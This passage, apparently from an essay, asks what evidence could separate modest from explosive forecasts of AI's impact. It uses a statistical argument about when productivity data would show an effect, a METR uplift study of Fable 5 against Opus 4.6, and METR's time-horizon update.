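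**Productivity growth.** The larger AI's effect on productivity growth, the sooner it would show in the data. Suppose that without AI, annual growth varies independently around a known average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An extra x points a year would then take about (3/x)² years to stand out from the noise by two standard errors. That is one year for an effect of three points, nine years for one point, 36 years for half a point, and more than 1,800 years for Acemoglu's 0.07 points. Productivity figures could soon confirm or rule out very fast growth, but they can't distinguish between modest forecasts in time to be useful.

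**AI research.** The two sides' predictions for the next year or two differ most here, and researchers have only begun to measure AI's effect. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

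That is a large gain from a few months of better models, but anyone can check the result of this task with a timer. If such tasks take up a third of a researcher's time and the rest of the work goes no faster, doing them 1.8 times as fast speeds up research as a whole by only 17%. People who expect an intelligence explosion will reply that AI is about to take over the rest of the work too.

METR's November update on capabilities fits either view just as easily. The time horizon kept growing exponentially, while models did badly at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise Kapoor. Kokotajlo would expect the same pattern a year before full automation. The evidence would favour one view over the other if the pace at Anthropic doubled again in 2027 without a matching rise in computing power, or if it stayed the same while the models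 kept improving.
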